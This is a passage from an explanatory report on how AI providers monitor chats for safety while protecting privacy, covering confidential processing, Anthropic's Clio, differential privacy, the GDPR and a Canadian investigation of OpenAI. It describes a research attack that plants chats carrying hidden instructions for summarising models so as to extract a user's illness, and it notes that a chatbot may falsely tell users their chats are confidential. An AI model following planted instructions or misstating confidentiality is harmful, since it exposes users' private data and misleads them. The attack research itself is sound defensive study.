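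Customer control also changes who can read an employee's chats. Suppose Ines works for a publisher and writes her crime novel at lunchtime on its account. Under PSP, OpenAI might learn only that someone had written about violence. The publisher would receive a fuller alert and could open the chat, which contains both her manuscript and a complaint about her manager. Ines might prefer that a stranger at OpenAI read it instead. Neither company's description of its system mentions a right for employees to know that their employer has opened their text.

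This problem is worse when the business customer runs an app for the public. If an alert concerns someone using a counselling service, for example, the people who review the conversation may know the user personally. The service could separate its reviewers from its counsellors, but PSP and EFS do not appear to require this.

### Checking the code

Even a very small signal can reveal sensitive information, because what it reveals depends on what the classifier is told to look for. A signal with ten categories and four levels of severity can take only 40 values, which is less information than six yes-or-no answers. But if someone changed the classifier's instructions so that "category 7" meant a planned merger or an attempt to form a union, the provider would receive a harmless-looking signal that revealed what the customer wanted to hide.

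Attestation would help if the software's fingerprint covered the instructions as well as the program, because changing the instructions would then change the fingerprint. The customer's key service would not release the keys until someone had approved the new version. Approval is only useful if someone has examined the software, and a hospital is unlikely to have staff who can judge a safety classifier. Publishing the classifier would let outside experts examine it but would help attackers practise getting past it. An independent auditor could instead inspect it in private and publish only the fingerprint of the version that passed.

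Software updates make this harder to sustain. A provider may want to change its classifiers every week as attackers find new tricks. A customer that examines every version would have to do a review each week, and might run outdated checks in the meantime. If it approved every version automatically, it would get little protection, because it would approve harmful ones too. The provider could record each version in a public, append-only log, which would at least prevent it from secretly giving one customer different software from the rest.

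Tetali also lists failures as a difficulty. If the checking software crashes on one conversation or suddenly flags half of a bank's traffic, engineers would normally look at the text that caused the problem. In a strict system they cannot, so they have to reproduce the fault with invented conversations or ask the bank for help. An emergency override would speed up repairs, but it would also give people a way to read the text. The attested software would have to include the override openly so that customers could see when it applied.

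Customers also have to trust the hardware to some degree. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas of processors by measuring how long calculations took or by tampering with the machine. Tampering is a concern here because the machines belong to the companies that customers want protection from, or to those companies' cloud hosts. Even so, an employee who wanted to read Noor's questions would find it much harder to attack a chip in a guarded data centre than to open a database. Protected hardware is therefore worthwhile against curious employees, even if it cannot stop a determined company or government.

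An announcement published by the Cloud Security Alliance describes OpenPCC, a standard for confidential AI processing whose code anyone can inspect. OpenPCC is designed to hide prompts and replies from every participant, store nothing and keep users anonymous. A provider could adopt its method of protecting text while it is being processed, but storing nothing and keeping users anonymous would prevent the comparisons across days and accounts that PSP and EFS were built to make.

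OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet published enough for outsiders to confirm that only software reads the text. Their promises may well be true, and large banks with expert staff helped to shape Anthropic's system. But a customer without the technical details is relying on a policy, a contract and its own logs. Gogia considered OpenAI's design entirely feasible and thought the hard part was verifying it. Until customers can check the software themselves or through someone they trust, they should take a provider's claim that it "cannot read" the text to mean that it has no authorised way to do so.

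### Why consumers are left out

PSP does not cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to those plans either. EFS is likewise only for businesses.

The reason is partly practical, since Martin has no cloud account to store his chats in and no security team to answer an alert. If he managed his own encryption key and lost it with his phone, he would lose his chat history too. Martin is also both the customer and the suspect, so alerting the customer would mean telling him that his threat against Paul had been noticed.

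A signal that gives only a category is also less useful for violence than for account theft. If someone logs in with stolen details, a provider can suspend the account without knowing what the thief wrote. But a signal reading "violence, high severity" would not show that Paul was the target or that he worked alone in the evenings. OpenAI could close Martin's account, but someone would have to read at least part of the conversation to judge whether the danger was credible enough for a referral and to give the police something to act on.

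Commercial pressure probably matters too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* links Anthropic's change to business users' concerns. Anthropic consulted more than 100 businesses on the design, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Consumers have no comparable way to negotiate. The practical obstacles do not rule out protected hardware for consumer chats, because the provider could run it without asking users to manage anything.

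In November 2025, during its dispute with *The New York Times* over access to chat logs, OpenAI said that its long-term plans for protecting consumers included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages. The user's device would hold the key, so OpenAI could not read the stored history. The company also planned automated safety checks, with a small, vetted team seeing only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. There is no public sign that OpenAI had launched this by December 2026, and its rules for consumer accounts still let authorised staff and service providers open chats.

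Even with client-side encryption, the model would have to read a message to answer it. Martin's phone would have to send the earlier turns with each new question, and the model and the safety check would have to read them, preferably in protected hardware. The check could then connect his question about nightfall with his threat in the same chat. If he had made the threat in a different chat, the check could connect the two only if his phone sent that chat too or OpenAI kept some note of the threat.

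OpenAI plans to let a team see serious cases, so the system would also need a way to release readable text. It could, for example, release a conversation only when the violence score passed a fixed threshold, and attestation could let outsiders confirm that this rule was in force. Staff would then have no general access to people's histories. But with a classifier like the one in the earlier example, most of the conversations released would still belong to innocent people.

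## Finding patterns of use without reading individual chats

A provider often needs to know how people use its service overall, such as how many ask about their health or whether a new kind of fraud is spreading. Software can read a large sample of chats and give staff only totals and short descriptions, so they don't have to read the chats themselves.

### How Clio works

Anthropic has published the most detail about a system of this kind, which it introduced in 2024 as Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a random sample of conversations, sometimes more than a million, into a map of topics:

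1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation, such as its language, its length or what the user asked for. Ordinary code counts the turns. A small Claude model summarises the request in a sentence or two, with instructions to leave out names, places and other private details.
2. **Group similar chats.** Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups, often thousands of them.
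3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Describe each group.** A larger Claude model reads some of the group's summaries, along with a few from neighbouring groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short description.
5. **Check for private details.** A model rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes the groups that fail.

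If the sample included Ines's chat, an analyst might see a group titled "Give feedback on crime fiction" and the number of chats in it, but not her manuscript. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic. On a similar set about harmful subjects, where accuracy matters more for safety, it assigned 84 per cent correctly. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

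Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long chats on several topics, where the summaries left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A summary of Ines's chat could therefore mention the break-in but not the novel.

For the privacy test, a model rated text from 5,000 real conversations on a five-point scale. A score of 1 or 2 meant the text could identify a person, a small group or an organisation, and a score of 3 meant it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10 per cent of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries. Every final group description scored 4 or 5.

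The rating model had scored 98 per cent on 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details. But the test of Clio measured what it reveals when nobody is trying to trick it. That test also relied on a model to recognise which details identify someone, and a neighbour may recognise a person from an age, sex and symptoms that would mean nothing to a stranger.

### Finding misuse

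Clio can reveal schemes that look harmless in any single chat. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but investigators concluded the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another group of accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexual roleplay, and a third group resold access to Claude. Because Clio groups chats by meaning, it caught some requests that a search for matching text would have missed.

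Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after releasing a model that could operate a computer.

Clio also helped find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The researchers had Claude rate 500,000 conversations for how worrying they seemed, then looked for groups where those ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Correcting the false alarms leaves reviewers with fewer innocent chats to open.

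This method depends on many similar chats, so it is no use for finding one dangerous person. If Martin is the only user asking about Paul's workshop, his chats will be grouped with many others about sunset times and won't stand out.

### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI used a different method for the study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). According to the HBS AI Institute, the researchers analysed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 without seeing what users had written. Software removed personal details, and classifiers then labelled the messages, for example as related to work or not. The study found that messages unrelated to work were growing faster than work messages.

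Clio writes a new description for each group, while OpenAI's classifiers choose labels from fixed lists. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI used five classifiers with up to 333 labels each and published only figures that combined at least 100 users. A label such as "health advice" can't repeat a user's words, so this method has fewer ways of leaking private information. But the classifiers can't identify a new kind of fraud that isn't on their lists.

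United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the study excluded business accounts, under-18s and logged-out users. It also notes that classifiers can misread subtle or multilingual conversations.

When nobody reads the chats, such misreadings are hard to catch. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR study about 250,000 conversations each. The teams wrote questions for Claude to answer about every chat, but they saw only the combined answers. They practised on the public WildChat collection, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude chats.

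If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't let it answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one, even when there was none. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using such answers to estimate how common a harm is.

### Removing personal details automatically

OpenAI runs Privacy Filter on chats before contractors read them. On April 22, 2026, it released a version that anyone can run on their own computer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The model processes a text once, labels each word and masks those in eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

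OpenAI tested the model on a standard set of examples after correcting errors in its labels. The model caught 98.1 per cent of the personal details, and 96.8 per cent of what it masked was personal.

If a long chat contains 20 personal details and the filter has a 98 per cent chance of catching each one independently, it has only about a two-in-three chance of catching them all. The filter can also do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. On one specialised task, the model scored 54 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall, and extra training on similar text raised this to 96 per cent. OpenAI uses its own specially trained version internally, which may perform differently.

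The eight categories do not include illnesses, jobs or family circumstances, so people in a small town could still recognise Martin and Paul even if the filter scored perfectly. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool.

### Attacks on summaries

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use Clio's summaries to learn a particular person's illness. They built a local copy of Clio rather than attacking Anthropic's service, and gave it 1,000 WildChat conversations plus an invented medical chat. The attacker knew the invented patient's age, sex and one symptom, and had a list of possible illnesses. The attacker also planted chats that resembled the patient's, so that Clio would group them together, and that contained hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries.

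Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right illness 22 per cent of the time. With the summaries, the best version of the attack was right for 39 per cent of patients when the copy ran on Claude models and 81 per cent when it ran on the open model Qwen. In a cautious version, the attacker named an illness only when a summary revealed one. The attacker did so for 17 per cent of patients with Claude and 65 per cent with Qwen, and was almost always right.

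Larger collections of chats gave patients more protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious attack succeeded for 26 per cent of patients when the collection held 1,000 chats, 8 per cent when it held 10,000 and 2 per cent when it held 100,000.

The cautious attack produced 163 group descriptions that gave away an illness, and Clio's final privacy check passed all of them. The checking model gave more than half of them the top mark, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and sex are common information. A stronger checking model did no better.

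Before publishing the outside teams' results, Anthropic commissioned specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the group descriptions. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to require many more users per group.

Anthropic considered attacks that use planted chats and judged them possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It announces the dates a study covers only afterwards, draws chats at random from a huge number, and has staff read every description before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or a friend of one, could know the plans in advance. They also built a version of the attack whose summaries look innocent to a human reader.

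For large studies, Anthropic has the stronger argument. In the experiments, the patient's chat was always in the collection. Suppose a real study randomly draws one chat in 1,000, and Clio drops groups of fewer than 50. The attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's chat would still have only a 0.1 per cent chance of being included. But this protection depends on the size of the service and the random draw. A narrow study of one rare disease would have much less of it, and the experiments show that Anthropic can't rely on a model to provide the missing protection.

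The experiments suggest that a provider can defend against attacks by filtering private details more thoroughly at each step, restricting who sees the results, requiring larger groups and using fixed labels instead of free descriptions. Each defence makes an attack harder, but none puts a limit on how much a clever attacker could learn.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets such a limit mathematically. The provider adds random noise to its results, so that they would be nearly as likely if one person's data were missing. The formal condition is:

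P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

D is the full set of chats, and D′ is the same set without one person's data. M is the method that produces the results, and S is any set of possible results. The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy.

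Suppose a provider publishes the number of chats about bankruptcy from a small town. The true number is 12 if Martin's chat is among them and 11 if it isn't. Before publishing, the provider adds a random whole number to the true number. It adds 0 with probability 1/3, 1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, 2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step.

| Published number | Probability with Martin's chat | Probability without it |
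|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 12 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 13 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

In every row, one probability is exactly twice the other, so e^ε is 2, ε is about 0.69, and δ is 0. Suppose a creditor thinks it equally likely that Martin did or didn't discuss bankruptcy. If the creditor then sees the number 12, they can reasonably raise their estimate that he did from 50 to 67 per cent, and no other published number would justify a higher estimate. This holds even if the creditor knows about every other chat in the town.

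The noise would make almost no difference to a count of 12,000, but it could hide a group of three. The guarantee also weakens if Martin has several chats in the data and the provider protects each one separately. With three chats, the factor of 2 becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the creditor's suspicion could rise to 89 per cent.

### What the noise costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied differential privacy to chat summaries at Google. The system adds noise when it groups the chats and again when it counts the chats in each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model writes each group's description from the most common keywords alone, so a secret that is not on the keyword list cannot reach the description.

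The researchers compared the results with those of a simplified Clio without such a guarantee. The total ε in this table is the sum of the ε values for the separate steps.

| Setting | Total ε | Share of Clio-style topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to about 300 at the high one, and descriptions became vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the system filed the chat under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model that compared the two kinds of summary usually chose the private ones, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the missing detail.

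Even the "high privacy" setting gives a weak guarantee. With ε at 5, the factor of 2 in Martin's example becomes 148, which in the worst case is enough to raise a suspicion from 50 to over 99 per cent. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, not to everything a user has written.

Real attackers may do much worse than the theoretical limit allows. Annamalai and colleagues tried their cautious attack on a version of Urania with ε at 25, where the formal guarantee is practically worthless. The noise still made the attack unreliable. The illnesses it named were right between 15 and 51 per cent of the time, depending on the models used, compared with every time against Clio. With ε at 50, the noise protected much less, and the attack on the Qwen version was always right.

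Liu and colleagues used a simpler test of their own to measure how well the summaries revealed whether a collection of 100 chats included a particular medical chat. The test scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. With only 200 runs, that difference could be due to chance.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applied it to requests for Gemini to create or edit pictures. These requests often involve photographs of users' families. Researchers are also looking for methods that lose less detail. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict guarantees, including an improved version of Urania.

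A provider can probably accept the loss of detail for broad questions, such as whether more people are asking for legal help. Misuse is harder to detect this way, because noise strong enough to protect a small innocent group would probably also hide a fraud run from 20 accounts.

### From a group back to an account

The claim that staff see only summaries applies only to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it does not apply the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. A minimum group size would make Clio discard evidence of a scheme run from five accounts before anyone saw it. These searches also cover some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention.

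In the spam case, safety staff investigated the accounts behind the suspicious group before Anthropic removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based solely on a Clio group. That protects users from an automatic ban, but it also means a person may open their chats next.

The two uses are also connected, because when a research study finds violations, Anthropic passes the combined results to its safety team. The results do not identify anyone, but the team could use them to decide what to search for next.

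Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* to remove private details when it uses Clio for research or to study overall use. A user who misses that condition could easily think the promise also covers safety searches. Differential privacy can't reconcile privacy with safety searches, because the noise it adds hides the information needed to trace a suspicious group to its members. A provider that wants both has to run two separate processes and make different promises about each.

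Tracing a group also brings in people who don't belong there. In Anthropic's tests, about 3 per cent of the chats in an average group were a poor fit. Those groups were based on topic, and Anthropic did not test groups based on judgments about behaviour. Anthropic's instructions also push the model slightly towards titles that clearly describe harm, so a title can sound worse than most of the chats under it. If Clio put Ines in a group called "Plan break-ins at occupied buildings", everyone in it would seem to be planning a burglary. Staff should need some evidence about her account in particular before opening her chat.

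## What users are told and what they can refuse

Users can refuse some uses of their chats, mainly training, but they cannot turn off safety monitoring, which providers make a condition of the service.

### What a user can turn off

ChatGPT users can stop OpenAI from training on their chats by changing a setting or using a temporary chat. They can also turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy*, which follows the company's general wording for countries outside Europe, lists these controls and several others. None of these controls stops OpenAI from monitoring "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent misuse.

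Claude users can refuse training in much the same way, except for flagged chats. Gemini users can turn off saved activity, although Google's reviewers may still read their chats for safety. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared developers' policies and found that Microsoft offered ways to opt out of training, while Google and Meta offered no clear way to do so.

### When a flag overrides the training setting

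Anthropic may train models on consumer chats that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the models can include ones for its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy.

Anthropic has good reasons for the exception. Real attempts at misuse are better training examples than invented ones, and without the exception, people planning misuse could keep their chats out of the training data by changing a setting. False alarms are useful too. Training a classifier on Ines's burglary scene, correctly labelled as fiction, could help it avoid flagging other novelists' work.

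But most of the people affected may be innocent. In the earlier example, about 1,000 of 1,090 flagged conversations were harmless. If Ines had opted out to keep her unpublished novel out of AI training, a classifier's mistake would have overridden her choice.

Anthropic used to train only on chats whose users had agreed, except that it reserved the right to train safety models on flagged chats. In August 2025, it announced that it would train on consumer chats unless users opted out, and Open Terms Archive recorded that the exception for flagged chats remained.

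The exception may now cover more than classifiers. In the 2026 privacy policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, Anthropic says it will use flagged chats for "model improvement", including to "advance AI safety research". That could include training Claude itself to behave more safely. Users who read only the summary in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* would not learn of the exception. Anthropic tells them there that they control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models.

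A narrower exception would cover only chats in which a reviewer had confirmed a violation. When Anthropic cleared people like Ines, it could ask for permission to use their chats. Some would refuse, so Anthropic would have fewer real examples of false alarms, but it could add invented ones.

### Notice, consent, contract and legitimate interest

Notice means telling people what will happen to their data. Users receive notice if they see an on-screen warning that people may review their chats, even if they object to the review.

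Consent is agreement that a user can refuse or withdraw without being penalised. A user can enter a contract with much less thought. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a person does so by accepting the terms or simply by using the service. A company relying on legitimate interest can use personal data without the user's agreement if it has a genuine need, the use is necessary to meet that need, and the user's own interests do not outweigh it.

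The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. The table shows the main grounds in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

| What OpenAI does | Its legal ground | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers prompts | Contract | Stop using the service |
| Uses past chats to personalise ads | Consent | Refuse, or withdraw consent later |
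| Trains models on chats | Legitimate interests | Turn training off |
| Monitors chats for misuse | Legal obligation, or legitimate interests where no law requires it | Object, if the ground is legitimate interests |
| Alerts a teenager's parents to danger | Vital interests, meaning the protection of someone's life | Unlink the accounts |

OpenAI therefore does not claim that European users have consented to safety monitoring. That claim would be hard to defend, because OpenAI would have to let anyone who refused keep using ChatGPT unmonitored. The contract with the user is also a doubtful legal basis. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that a company can rely on the contract only for data processing that is objectively indispensable to the service the user signed up for, and a chatbot can answer Martin without checking whether he is dangerous.

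Anthropic relies on a similar mix of grounds to investigate abuse, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. Anthropic also relies on consent when users choose to verify their identity with biometric data, such as a face scan. A critic named Chib objected that Anthropic does not explain what happens to people who decline. If they lost their accounts, their consent would not be free.

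Legitimate interest gives users fewer choices than consent but imposes duties on the company. The GDPR also bars a company from collecting more personal data than it needs or keeping it in identifiable form longer than it needs. Evidence on how much data monitoring requires is therefore legally important. If a classifier can catch requests for nerve agents from a single exchange, a company would struggle to show that it needs to routinely read a year of chats for that purpose. It would also struggle to justify storing data for 30 days if 7 days would let it catch almost as many attacks.

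European users can also object, for reasons specific to their situation, to monitoring that a company justifies by legitimate interests. A lawyer might object because her chats contain clients' secrets. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override hers.

The Meta judgment also held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent or prosecute crime, because that purpose is unrelated to its business. It can share such information where a law requires it to. OpenAI can therefore more easily justify monitoring Martin to prevent misuse of its service than to help the police. If Paul's life were in danger, OpenAI could cite his vital interests, but that ground suits an emergency better than routine scanning of everyone's chats.

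### Sensitive data

The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, sexual life, religion, political opinions and some other subjects. A company may use such information only under a special exemption, and legitimate interest does not qualify. In the Meta case, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, this rule covers all of the data, even if only one item is sensitive.

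Chat logs are full of sensitive data, and none of the exemptions for processing it fits routine safety scanning well. If a provider relied on explicit consent, users would have to be able to refuse. The exemption for vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. The exemption for substantial public interests needs a basis in EU or national law. OpenAI lists no separate exemption for sensitive data in its table of legal grounds.

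A classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts is meant to detect information about health. Its provider could argue that it does not look for sensitive information and cannot know that a message mentions an illness until software has read it, but that argument is weak given the classifier's purpose. The same court accepted a somewhat similar argument for search engines in 2019, when it applied the rule to them only within their powers and capabilities. A law that expressly allowed checks for suicidal thoughts and limited what providers could do with the results would be a much safer basis.

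### What four Canadian regulators found

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), published on May 6, reports the findings of the federal regulator and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. It examines how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023, and does not assess later models. The regulators questioned OpenAI's staff and tested ChatGPT themselves, but OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems.

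OpenAI used some users' chats to refine both models. It separated the chats from users' accounts, filtered out certain identifiers, and told the employees and contractors who read them to exclude personal information. It argued that people gave implied consent by choosing to type personal details after it told them how it used chats.

The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators disagreed and said OpenAI should have obtained express consent, meaning a clear agreement to this particular use. The chats could include sensitive information, and the filter did not remove information such as opinions or health details. The regulators also found that users could not reasonably have expected the practice. When ChatGPT launched, many people probably did not know what training on their chats involved, including that human trainers might read them.

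OpenAI had warned users not to share sensitive information and told them that it might review chats and use them for training. But in the regulators' tests, account holders saw this notice only once, when they created the account. People without an account saw it only after their first prompt and reply. Someone who borrowed another person's account might never see it.

The three regulators said users had to have a choice because training was useful to OpenAI but "not integral" to the service. By October 2023, a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. The regulators did not treat this as approval. Many users would not have known about the option, and until April 2024, anyone who opted out in the settings lost their chat history, which the regulators called a deceptive design. Some people using ChatGPT on a phone without an account had no opt-out setting until November 2025.

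Quebec's regulator was more lenient about the notice. It found that OpenAI had told account holders and app users enough, but not people who used the website without an account. It also found that OpenAI had left training on by default, which broke a Quebec rule, in force since September 2023, that requires privacy settings to start at their most protective level. The company argued that users had made an active choice by clicking "continue". The regulator replied that clicking it only let users choose whether to use ChatGPT, and that the law also entitled them to choose whether to allow a more intrusive setting.

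All four regulators criticised OpenAI for launching the models without a finished policy on keeping and deleting personal information. OpenAI kept chats selected for training for up to three years and had no schedule for deleting raw text collected from the web. It has since adopted formal rules, which the federal regulator accepted with conditions. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI still broke the law, because it keeps retired training data as a scientific record without having clearly told users of that purpose. The Quebec regulator recommended anonymising the data.

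Canada's federal privacy regulator now accepts implied consent for training future models on chats, partly because OpenAI has a better filter and the public is more familiar with AI training. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators made no finding on these changes. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised that within three months of the report it would show its notice to people without accounts before their first prompt. The regulators also recommended a permanent, conspicuous notice in ChatGPT, but OpenAI's listed commitments don't include one.

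### From training to monitoring

The Canadian findings on chats concern training, so they do not establish that safety monitoring needs express consent. The regulators also urged OpenAI to have robust measures against uses of ChatGPT that break its usage policies, which would be difficult without checking how people use it. It is also easier to argue that monitoring is part of the service than that training is, because Paul could be hurt if nobody checked for threats.

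People who did not realise that human trainers might read their chats had little reason to expect safety reviewers to read them either. A notice they saw once, perhaps a year ago, is weak evidence that they understood this could happen. Safety review can also pose a greater privacy risk than the use of chats for training. OpenAI separated the training chats from users' accounts, but a provider must be able to trace a flagged chat to an account to act on it.

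The findings are most relevant to training on flagged chats. The regulators did not investigate Anthropic, but their reasoning would make it hard for the company to claim that someone like Ines, who had expressly refused training, had implicitly consented to it. Anthropic would need to justify the exception on other grounds.

Quebec's rule on default settings helps users less. It requires companies that offer privacy settings to make the protective option the default. Providers offer consumers no setting for safety monitoring, so this particular rule may not cover it.

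If a practice becomes acceptable once enough people have heard of it, as the federal regulator's change of position suggests, a company can start without permission and wait for the public to get used to it. Growing familiarity with AI is a poor reason to relax the limits on who reads a conversation or what they do with it.

### What users know and expect

Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 regular British chatbot users in June and July 2024. They found that 54 per cent did not know companies could use their chats to improve models, 36 per cent knew, and about 10 per cent thought companies did not do this. Most (77 per cent) were unsure whether they could opt out, and only 14 per cent knew that they could. These figures are more than two years old, and awareness has probably grown since. They also concern training, which companies make visible through an opt-out setting. Safety review has no such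 setting, so awareness of it may well be lower.

*Beyond PII* (2025) cites research by Malki and colleagues in which people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls, and many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting their data would do. For example, someone who turns off training to keep people from reading their chats has misunderstood what that setting does.

Respondents to the survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) considered chat data more sensitive than the contents of their emails, though less sensitive than text messages or phone conversations. They were unwilling to let chatbots see their emails, search history or devices in return for better features, even a subscription worth $200 a month. Their refusal doesn't show whether they would accept safety checks, which protect other people rather than improve the respondents' own service.

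The wording and timing of a warning seem to matter. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user of Bard (now Gemini) who remembered Google's explicit notice about human reviewers and advised others not to enter private information. Some users complained that ChatGPT had no similar warning. The Canadian investigation suggests that OpenAI did give a warning but showed it so rarely that people missed or forgot it.

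Better notice will not necessarily change users' behaviour. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey about chatbots that join group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Discord. Many people underestimated what the bots could see, especially deleted messages and metadata (information about a message or its sender). But even those who understood this well usually kept using the bots because they found them useful. Their continued use does not show that they approved of everything the company did with their messages.

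*PrivacySIM* also reproduces a question from another survey, which asked people whether it would be appropriate to share all their ChatGPT conversations and their names with a large US technology company to fight terrorism. A useful study of monitoring would change one part of that scenario at a time, because people might accept software scanning a chat for threats but object to a contractor reading it, or accept both if someone's life were at risk.

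Providers could make their notices much clearer by telling users, before the first message, that software checks every chat, that people may read the chats it flags, and that opting out of training changes neither. A permanent link beside the text box would help users who forget. This information should come from the provider because a chatbot may wrongly say that chats are confidential when a user asks.

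### People who cannot consent in the ordinary way

**Children.** OpenAI bars children under 13 and requires parental permission for users under 18. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR lets children give it themselves from age 16, though countries may lower that age to 13. In Quebec, the age is 14. These consent ages matter less for safety monitoring, because companies rarely rely on consent for it. When companies rely on legitimate interest, the GDPR requires them to give particular weight to a child's interests.

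A parent's permission may not protect the child. OpenAI lets parents and teenagers link their accounts and can alert the parent to a serious safety concern. If a 15-year-old writes that she is afraid of her father, an alert to him could put her in more danger. A provider should have someone check for this risk before sending an alert, even though another adult would then read what she wrote.

Providers also have to work out which users are children. OpenAI estimates users' ages, and Anthropic may ask people to confirm their age or identity. Protecting children can therefore require collecting more information about adults.

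**Employees.** When Ines writes on her publisher's account, the publisher has agreed to the terms for her. OpenAI says administrators of a business account may access its users' content and control their accounts. Even if she opened a separate account with her work email address, OpenAI could tell her employer that it existed.

Asking Ines to consent would not solve this, because European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The publisher needs another legal ground for reading her chats, and before she starts, it should tell her who can open them and why. She would not learn from a general clause in a staff handbook that her manager might see her complaint about him.

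Someone who opens a chatbot because they want to die is in no state to study a privacy notice. They may have accepted the terms a year earlier to get help with a spreadsheet. A prominent warning that strangers might read the chat could stop them from asking for help, but hiding that possibility would exploit their distress.

Software can often respond to distress without a human reading the conversation. If the danger seemed immediate, protecting the person's life would be a better justification for human review than the fact that they once accepted the terms. But a provider should not treat every sad conversation as an emergency, because that would let it use a justification meant for rare cases to read many people's private thoughts.

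Paul, who is only mentioned in Martin's chat, never had a chance to refuse. The chat may contain Paul's name and habits, and if Martin connected his phone's contacts to ChatGPT, OpenAI would also upload Paul's details from the address book.

The GDPR generally requires a company to tell people when it gets their data from someone else, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. Contacting everyone users mention would be impractical and would reveal what the users had written. Anthropic instead publishes a general privacy policy for people who do not use Claude.

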